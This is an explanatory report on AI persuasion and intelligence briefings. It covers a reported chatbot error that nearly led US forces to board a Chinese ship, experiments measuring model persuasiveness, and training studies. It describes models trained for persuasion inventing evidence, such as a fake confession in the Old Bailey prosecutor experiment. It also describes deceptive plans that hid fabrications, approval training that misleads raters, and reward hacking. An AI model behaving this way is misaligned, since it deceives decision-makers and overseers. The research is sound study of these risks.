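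According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, the analyst entered the information into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report within the military. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

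The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and the other two described military aircraft already in the air. Each of these details therefore comes from only two sources.

Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It isn't known who asked for the second look, or why. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with the discovery, but it seems to have confused the person who found the error with the person who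 made it.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders can't judge whether the chatbot's mistake was absurd or fairly understandable. Equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, for instance, would be easy to misread.

The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have confirmed or denied the story since. Two House Democrats cited the near-miss in their October letter to Trump, but that doesn't confirm it. In China, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) also took its account of the incident from CNN,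 and quoted Shen Yi, a Fudan University academic, on the danger of putting speed before verification. Someone who read about the ship in five newspapers could easily think five newsrooms had confirmed it, when all of them were relying on the same four people.

### Error without evidence of tuning

Nothing public suggests that anyone tuned the ship report for persuasion. No account describes the analyst asking for a more alarming version or picking the most striking of several drafts, and nobody has reported that the chatbot's developer trained it to change readers' beliefs. A chatbot that misreads a manifest could make the same mistake for any reader, including one with no power to act on it.

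If the chatbot had gone through the usual post-training on people's approval, that training might have made it more likely to give a definite answer instead of saying that the manifest was unclear. The same could be true of a government system, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. But a single error can't show whether the chatbot's mistakes tended towards alarm.

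The second use of AI is harder to classify. Ynet says military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable, so putting a chatbot's guess into that format made it more believable without adding any evidence. This wasn't tuning in the sense used here, because the analyst would presumably have used the same format for a correct report. But it may have had a similar effect on readers, who would probably have been warier of the same guess in an email that began "the chatbot thinks". Officials discovered the AI's role only when they looked closely, which suggests that the report didn't make it obvious.

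### How the two cases compare

The commission had strong evidence of how the briefs on Iraq were slanted, but none on whether the slant changed a decision. If CNN's sources are right, the report about the ship led armed forces to start preparing an operation. But there is no sign that anyone had shaped that report to persuade, and the accounts don't identify the official who ordered the preparations. Neither case shows that a draft tuned for impact changed what a senior official decided.

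The errors also got through in different ways. The agencies had been studying Iraq's weapons for over a decade, and dissenters could object to the estimate at a formal coordination meeting. The ship report seems to have gone from one analyst to the whole military during a war, and no account mentions a second agency checking it first. The war probably made people quicker to act on the report, though CNN's sources didn't say how much time anyone had.

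A late check worked for the ship but not for Iraq. In early 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to remove every doubtful claim from the speech he was about to give to the United Nations. Some CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball by then, but Powell never heard them. Without them, even a sceptical reader could do little, and Curveball's claims stayed in the speech. The question about the ship was much narrower, and the officials who asked it could apparently trace the answer back to what the analyst had typed into a chatbot.

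There seems to be no publicly documented case of a senior official being misled by a briefing that was both AI-drafted and tuned for its effect. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The commission needed access to thousands of documents to show that the Iraq briefs had repeated a few sources, and the ship story became public only because four people talked to reporters.

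## How the persuasive power of AI is measured

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one kind of experiment. A participant marks how far she agrees with a statement, such as "Britain should spend more on defence", on a scale from 0 to 100. She then reads a text written by a model, or chats with a model instructed to change her mind, and marks the scale again. A control group picked at random from the same pool answers the same questions but chats about something harmless or not at all. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final answers.

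The control group accounts for changes in opinion that would have happened without the AI text. If people who read the text end at an average of 60 and the control group ends at 52, the persuasive effect is 8 points, regardless of how far either group moved from its starting point. Because this effect is an average, the text may have moved every reader by 8 points, or one reader in ten by 80 points and the rest not at all.

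Most of these experiments measure agreement with a policy, such as higher defence spending. Unlike a belief about the world, such agreement has no correct level, so the experiments can show that a text changed readers' opinions but not whether it brought them closer to the truth. Nearly all the readers were members of the public taking paid online surveys.

### The largest experiments

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, testing how well 19 models could persuade British adults on 707 political issues, including some in foreign policy and defence. They report 76,977 participants, but this count may include some people more than once, since a reading note on the published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357.

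A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers used AI to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages and rate the accuracy of each by checking it against the web. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages from one of the models, and their accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the AI's.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
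|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 | Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same |
| Told the model to use facts and evidence | 10.60, against 8.34 with a basic instruction | 62% of claims accurate, against 78% with other instructions (newer GPT-4o) |
| Gave the model personal information about the reader | +0.43 | – |
| Had a reward model pick each reply (open models) | +2.32 | 2.22 points fewer accurate claims |
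| Fine-tuned on successful dialogues (open models) | +0.26, which could be chance | 4.89 points more accurate claims |
| Used the newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | 12.53 points fewer accurate claims |

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Among commercial models, which developers had post-trained in different ways, the bigger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o came out less than eight months apart and were probably the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. An agency that swaps one version of a commercial model for the next could make its drafts more persuasive without anyone there deciding to.

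The most effective of the eight instructions was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. Telling the model to appeal to the reader's moral values, or to draw out her views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. A slanted briefing may therefore be hard to spot by its rhetoric, because a good analyst would also tell a junior colleague to use plenty of evidence.

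Personal information about participants increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, and by less than one point with every method the researchers used to supply it. But the researchers had only survey answers, such as participants' age, party and explanation of their opinion. A minister's private office knows much more about the minister.

Using a reward model to pick replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The team did not go on to use reinforcement learning.

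A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. This decline matters less for a briefing than for a political campaign, because officials often decide within hours of reading a briefing.

### More claims, and more wrong ones

The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions. The AI checker rated 81% of the claims accurate, which meant a score above 50 out of 100.

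But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate, as the table shows for reward modelling, the evidence instruction and the newer GPT-4o. Training on persuasive text doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. When the researchers fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues, the share of accurate claims rose by almost five percentage points, while persuasion hardly changed.

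Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations that, by their estimates, combined the most persuasive features. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The models made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. This means each conversation had six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

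The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the other conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If the errors are only a by-product of making many claims, a better model might avoid them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides one piece of evidence for this. It tested a newer chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the earlier average. The chatbot was still persuasive, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

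That result comes from a single model in a single study. Even if it held for every model, it would be only partly reassuring, because all of this fact-checking checks each claim separately. A draft that quotes four reports pointing to war and omits the other eight could score 100%.

### A page instead of a conversation

A briefing is usually a page, so the most relevant result in these experiments is a side test. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than its message, an advantage of 41%, and for GPT-4.5 the figures were 3.60 points and 52%. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of the message alone:

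GPT-4o: 2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

GPT-4.5: 3.60 / 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points

So a text that takes about a minute to read moved people about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as far as the conversation did. If a briefing shifted an official's estimate of a threat by a similar amount, most of her decisions would stay the same, because her estimate would start well above or below the point at which she would act. The shift would matter when she was already close to that point. For example, if she would act at 50% and her estimate was 45%, a 5-point increase would be enough.

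These messages openly argued for positions on subjects that most British adults have opinions about. A briefing claims to be neutral, and its reader may have no opinion yet, so 7 points could well underestimate a briefing's effect. It could also be an overestimate, since an official reads many documents on the same subject and has people to ask about them. An official who questions a chatbot directly, as Trump reportedly did with Grok, is closer to the conversation condition.

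### Comparisons with paid human persuaders

Using AI to draft briefings changes little if the human drafters it replaces were just as persuasive. Early comparisons with humans gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models can be as persuasive as people, but that this depends heavily on the set-up. Differences in set-up explained 82% of the variation between studies, but the analysis had only twelve estimates, so some of that fit may be due to chance.

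*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known early results, from a study in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or a human opponent. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information about its opponent. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.43-point effect of personal information found by Hackenburg and colleagues. Their samples were far larger, which is a reason to trust the smaller effect, but personal information may also help more in a structured debate than in a chat.

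*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were all more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched.

The comparison most like a briefing is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid members of the public to answer two-choice quiz questions correctly, including some forecasts. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them, argued for one of the answers. The partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

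Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. They got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Those two figures average about 69%, so people did no better with Claude than alone if it argued for the right answer half the time.

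Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further one. Part of the reason seems to be that quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became less willing to follow it afterwards. Their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, and there was no such drop with human persuaders. An official might learn to discount a drafting tool in the same way, but only on subjects where she already knows the answer and so has less need of a briefing.

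The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with increasingly skilled human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The audience did not know whether it was talking to a person or a machine.

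| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament, about 3 hours | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

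None of the 275 laypeople and debaters did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking with Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a canvasser. Among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

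Most of the models' lead came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

That kind of speed should matter much less in a briefing, because a staff officer may have a day to write a page, and the page is the same length whoever writes it. On that evidence, a model may be no more persuasive on paper than a very skilled human advocate. But few staff officers argue as well as a champion debater, and the software would give all of them a draft of about that standard in seconds.

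Readers' poor ability to notice errors is more worrying. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, people were barely more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned just as much. These readers had a few minutes and no staff, but an official reading a one-page brief between meetings may not have much more time or help.

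### How developers and public institutes test their models

AI developers and public institutes, by contrast, run persuasion tests to decide whether a model is safe to release and under what limits. The UK institute publishes its results but keeps most of the transcripts private, partly because conversations labeled by how persuasive they were could be used to train a more persuasive model. An agency that logged which AI drafts its senior readers accepted would be building a similar dataset.

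OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its main safety process. The trial version of its framework for dangerous capabilities tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, tracks three risks and does not include persuasion. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

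There are reasonable arguments for the change. A persuasive model can't kill thousands of people as directly as a pathogen can, and rules on use may suit the problem better than a capability limit. But limits on campaigning and lobbying wouldn't obviously apply to a defence ministry that uses ChatGPT to write an options paper for its own minister.

Other developers did the opposite. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation, alongside those on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both companies' models are now on the Pentagon's portal. In Europe, providers that sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing their most capable models for harmful manipulation.

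Google DeepMind has published the most detailed test of this kind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others to a model given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. The control group read one-sided information cards. The researchers then gave people chances to act on their new views, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

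When instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. But the two versions were about equally effective on public policy, and both usually beat the cards. In the investment task, the version told to manipulate did better on one measure. On health, the version without such instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences people, and a result from one subject or country may not hold in another.

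The company also included the results in its report on Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The experiment compares the odds that people change their minds after a chat with the odds after reading cards. Someone at the company still has to set the threshold for manipulation by judging how large a difference is too large.

Google DeepMind (2026) separates harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, from persuasion with facts and evidence, which it calls beneficial. The most worrying briefings fall between the two. A page of true but selectively chosen reports contains no appeals to guilt or false promises, so a count of the eight tactics would not flag it. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation to include misrepresenting information, but selective omission isn't one of the tactics they counted.

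Some tests, such as the one introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), measure whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) used that test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Such refusals offer an official little protection, because a request to make a briefing's paragraph on submarines punchier isn't extreme, and no developer would want its model to refuse it.

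The automated tests also give different rankings of models' persuasiveness. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. Software did all the scoring, and in most tests other models played the people being persuaded. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Seven models came first on at least one test, including Claude Fable 5.1, which came first on two and last on another.

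Refusals caused part of the disagreement between the tests. In one designed by OpenAI, for example, the model plays a con artist asking for donations, and a model that refuses scores zero however persuasive it might be. Excluding refusals would have raised the agreement, but the tests would still have disagreed a good deal. A low score on any one test is therefore weak evidence that a drafting model is unpersuasive. For an agency choosing such a model, the most useful of the nine tests is probably the one in which the model rewrites a human's text to make it more persuasive, because staff officers ask for something similar when they want a stronger draft.

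### Expert readers, secrets, authority and stakes

None of these experiments tested senior officials, and the closest evidence on expertise is limited. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge seems to have made people slightly harder to persuade. But the better-informed participants were still members of the public, and the figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect.

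The experiments also used public topics, such as defence spending. Participants had heard the arguments before and could look up anything else they wanted to know. An official reading a briefing about two submarines may have no earlier opinion and no outside source to check. That probably makes her easier to persuade, though none of these experiments varied how much participants could check.

The persuaders in the chat experiments were strangers with no standing, whereas a briefing arrives under an agency's name, often from someone the official has trusted for years. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and that their AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know. In a briefing, a trusted colleague may be delivering the AI's text, which would combine the AI's persuasive writing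 with the colleague's relationship with the official.

Participants risked losing at most a bonus of a few pounds, and Akbulut and colleagues note that an experiment cannot ethically cause real harm. Someone deciding on a military strike has much stronger reasons to question what she reads, though she may have much less time to do so.

Researchers could close some of these gaps without putting anyone at risk. The design that Liu and colleagues used needs only questions with known answers, so retired officials could read competing briefings on old, declassified crises and estimate the probability of an outcome before and after each one. That would measure whether a persuasive draft moved experienced readers' estimates towards or away from what happened.

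## Why training for persuasion produces false claims

In the British experiments, false claims persuaded people no better than true ones, yet the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A likely reason is that training for persuasion rewards any sentence that changes beliefs, whether or not it is true, and a model can invent strong evidence as easily as it can quote weak evidence.

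Suppose a model writes two drafts about the submarines. One cites the cancelled leave and raises the official's estimate of the chance of war by 10 percentage points. The other also cites an invented intercept and raises the estimate by 30. If training rewards only the shift in belief, it makes invented intercepts more likely, even though nobody asked for them. The best evidence that this happens comes from small models arguing with simulated readers. Some related work used real people, but none of it involved officials or briefings.

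### A prosecutor with a fixed file

Wei and colleagues based their experiment on 1,221 criminal trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a numbered list of evidence, so any cited document or witness that isn't on the list must be a fabrication. In an open conversation about defence spending, someone would have to check each claim against the whole web.

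A small model played the prosecutor and saw the full list. A larger model played the juror and saw only the prosecutor's arguments and a summary of the case. In each of three turns, the prosecutor wrote an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replied with a probability of guilt. A neutral juror started at 50%, while a sceptical juror, instructed to demand overwhelming proof, started at 10%.

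The prosecutor's reward for a case was

(final belief − starting belief) + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score encouraged the model to lay out its answer correctly. Training ran for 100 rounds of adjustment. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward didn't depend on honesty.

Training increased how far the two main models moved the sceptical juror on average, from 0.49 to 0.86 for the model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

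The juror started at 10% and moved up by an average of 86 percentage points, to 96%. With an average that high, the juror can have finished at 50% or below in at most 8% of cases. A reader could therefore learn very little from the verdict about how strong the evidence was, just as a reader learns little from the warnings of a drafter who always warns.

Training against the sceptical juror produced more false claims than training against the neutral one. By the end of training, the smaller model used false information in 73% of cases with the neutral juror and in nearly all cases with the sceptical one. This is probably because a juror whose belief starts at 10% can be moved further, and because the model earns less reward for ordinary evidence when the juror discounts weak arguments.

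The models also made up substantially more claims than before in settings they had not been trained on, when they played a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. The 8-billion-parameter model's count of made-up claims more than doubled.

### An invented confession

One of the transcripts shows how the inventions arise. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in Gutteridge's room, and both men had denied seeing the bag. After the first argument, the juror stood at 45% and complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession.

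In its next turn, the model told the court about a written confession in Gutteridge's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from a public house, though the collection of trials ends in 1913. Neither item was on the list. In its written reasoning, the model had noted what the juror found missing and then moved straight to "revealing" it, in effect using the juror's objection to decide what evidence to invent.

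The fixed file may also explain why false claims multiply even when they aren't especially persuasive. A model arguing about defence spending can draw on almost unlimited true facts, but a model acting as prosecutor has perhaps a dozen items. Once it has used the helpful ones, it can only repeat them, exaggerate them or make up new ones. A briefing on two submarines has the same problem, because the file contains a limited number of reports, most of which may be weak.

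In 8,800 transcripts, after adjustment for the case, the model and the instructions, large belief shifts were associated with making things up, but also with telling the juror outright what probability to hold and with logical argument. Training could in principle have produced a better honest advocate, but under this reward it could reinforce whichever successful method the model found most easily.

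### Whether the model can recognise its own inventions

To separate deception from hallucination, Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models that had made them whether the claims were accurate. In one version of the test, they showed the model the case and the evidence list before asking. In the other, they replayed the trial up to the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the question, which the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

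The models rejected some claims and accepted others as real evidence. They made more mistakes in the replayed trial than when they answered outside it. They also made more mistakes after training than before, even though the later fabrications were more blatant.

A correct answer to the question doesn't prove that the model was lying earlier, because the question prompts the model to compare what it wrote with the evidence list, which it may never have done while writing.

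If a staff officer asks the drafting model, in the same conversation, whether the intercept in its draft is real, she is using the form of question that these models answered worst. Asking in a new session with the source file attached should work better, though nobody has tested that on briefings.

### Remedies

Wei and colleagues then tried to remove the misconduct while keeping the persuasion. They sorted 42 tactics into 31 permitted and 11 forbidden. The forbidden tactics include distorting the facts, by inventing or misquoting evidence for example, and coercing the reader, by dictating a verdict or impersonating the court for example.

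| Remedy | Change in forbidden tactics, 4-billion model | Change in forbidden tactics, 8-billion model | Result of persuasion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted and forbidden tactics in the instructions | −6.2% at the start | −13.8% at the start | The benefit faded |
| List, plus clean examples by the same model | −19.2% at the start | −27.2% at the start | The benefit faded |
| List, plus clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% at the start | −16.4% at the start | Much of the benefit faded |
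| List, plus a penalty for each forbidden tactic | −56.7% at the end | −55.3% at the end | The benefit lasted, but persuasion grew less |
| List, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | −72.1% at the end | −60.5% at the end | The benefit lasted, with a better balance |
| Training to detect fabrications | Almost none | Almost none | Detection became nearly perfect |

Instructions did not prevent false claims. In a trial for assault, the smaller model listed false claims among the tactics it would avoid, then presented a letter it had made up. It dated the letter November 1, 1849, and called that a week before the assault, though the charge put the assault on November 3. It also described the letter as a threat by the defendant, but the text threatened him. A staff officer who read only the model's stated plan would have found nothing wrong.

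The penalty worked better because it changed the reward itself. Each forbidden tactic now subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward, and the largest possible gain with the sceptical juror was 0.9. But with the list and the penalty, the belief shift grew by only about a quarter over training, far less than when the reward depended on persuasion alone.

The formula could still reward lying. If an invented confession takes the juror from 45% to 90%, the model gains 0.45 and loses 0.3, for a net gain of 0.15. The penalty also counts each tactic only once per case, so inventing six documents carries the same penalty as inventing one.

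This may help explain why the penalty removed more coercion than distortion. A model can drop a phrase like "I urge you to update your belief" and keep the rest of its argument, but if it drops an invented confession, it loses evidence the argument relies on. Distortion is the greater danger in a briefing because it is harder to spot, whereas an official would probably notice a draft that told her what probability to hold.

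Near-perfect detection of fabrications made little difference for a similar reason. As long as the reward depends on how much beliefs shift, a model that can spot a fabrication still gets a higher reward for using it. The penalty, by contrast, led the models to use fewer forbidden tactics, though they did not get much better at recognising fabrications.

Wei and colleagues also show the trial of Ackerman and Gutteridge after training with the list, the clean examples and the penalty. The note and the video no longer appear. The prosecutor argues from the constable's evidence and takes the juror to 35% after one turn and 82% after two. But in those turns it never mentions Ackerman's wife, who testified that she had put the bag on her own bed and didn't know how it reached the back room.

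That omission broke no rule, because the rules let the prosecutor choose its evidence and none of the 11 forbidden tactics covers leaving things out. The permitted tactics even include time pressure and presenting information that confirms the reader's existing beliefs. The best remedy in the experiment therefore produces an honest-sounding advocate, which would suit the recommendation in an options paper but not a briefing.

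The figures also depend on an AI auditor, the same model that played the juror. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them. That is reassuring, although people may be more likely to accept a verdict they have been shown than to reach the same one independently.

### Training on approval

Training on people's approval can have a similar effect when people can't tell true answers from false ones. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval on the reading task rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed.

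The damage was larger among wrong answers. Readers accepted 41.0% of them before training with one reward model and 65.1% afterwards. With another, built from public votes on chatbot answers, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, so they hadn't become lazier. The model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and readers found the evidence it invented afterwards more convincing.

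Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on computer programs. The training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest checks, because the student programmers who judged them also wrote mostly simple checks. It produced faulty programs that passed the students' own checks and were harder to read. Similarly, a drafting model trained on what the front office accepts could learn which facts the front office usually looks up and make its errors in others.

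The researchers also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem was the gap between what people approve and what is true, not reinforcement learning itself.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases flattery when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. If the same reasoning holds for false claims, training for approval does no harm on questions that raters can check and the most harm on forecasts and secret reporting, where a confident invention can outscore an honest "we don't know". *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models that serve users' well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models overly flattering.

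El and Zou tested simulated customers and social media users as well as voters, and harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, was from a low base, as the share of posts with disinformation went from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the one exception, also on social media, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

These rates are far below those in the Old Bailey experiment, perhaps because El and Zou trained less aggressively, with a single pass over messages that audiences had preferred. But small errors can matter a great deal in a briefing. One of their models wrote that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people, when the figure in the source was at least 78. A reader would not notice the error, and a checker might dismiss it as a slip.

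Part of the result also held for people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This supports using simulated audiences to predict what people will like, at least for shopping. It doesn't show that the descriptions people preferred were the false ones.

### Learning from persuasive examples

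A developer can also make a model more persuasive by training it to imitate persuasive text, without rewarding it for changing minds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* tested this on 835 Americans, who read short texts on ten political questions. The researchers started with a small model they had trained on conspiracy websites, partly to stop it from refusing requests to be more persuasive. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other.

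Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. The final stage, which is closer to training on a reward, raised it only to 0.185, a difference that could easily be chance. The pairs used in that stage came from the same collection as the arguments, so there may have been little left to learn.

The study measured attitudes but not accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra persuasion came with more false claims. Its results also need some caution, because texts by GPT-4 changed readers' attitudes no more than neutral texts did, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger British experiments. Together with the British finding that imitation didn't reduce accuracy, the study suggests only that persuasion training doesn't have to work like the Old Bailey game. A model trained by imitation copies the honesty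 or dishonesty of its examples, whereas one trained with a reward can learn tricks that no example contained.

### Why an opponent changes the result

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* that selecting for persuasion helps models reason. They had two AI debaters read a story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. An AI judge that couldn't see the story picked the winner. The team began with 35 short instructions telling debaters, for example, to use statistics, flatter or lie, and had another model rewrite the best ones over 20 generations. One version of the experiment kept the instructions that won debates, while the other kept those that helped the judge find the right answer.

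Accuracy usually drops when a method moves from practice questions to new ones. This drop was up to 13.94% smaller for instructions selected for winning than for those selected for helping the judge. The instructions selected for winning also did as well or better on the new questions in many of the tests.

The advantage is real but limited. Instructions selected for truth often did better on the practice questions, which widens the gap between their practice scores and their scores on new questions without making them worse on the new ones. The clearest gains came from small sets of questions, and selection for truth had a slight edge with 100 questions and a mid-sized model. Reedi and colleagues also changed only the models' instructions, not their training.

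Still, persuasion stayed closer to the truth in this set-up than in the Old Bailey game, probably because there was an opponent. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor no defence counsel. They also told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that everything it revealed was true, so no one in the courtroom had any reason to dispute the note or the video.

A simple example shows what an opponent does to the incentive. Say an honest debater wins half the time. A lie raises that to 80% if it goes unchallenged, but exposure cuts it to 10%. If the opponent exposes the lie with probability q, the liar wins with probability

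0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.8 − 0.7q.

An advocate gains by lying only when that figure is above 0.5, which requires q to be below about 43%. A lone advocate has a q of zero, so it always gains by lying. The case for debate rests on the premise, set out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

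*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) directly compared models trained to win debates with models trained to persuade a judge with no opponent present. AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had more training, but training the unopposed models did not improve the judges' accuracy.

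Newer work, also with AI judges, finds that the benefit depends on which models are used. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), adding a critic reduced the judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three combinations of models but had no effect in two others. The critic helped most when it was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a weak judge also benefited when the first debater could reply to the critic.

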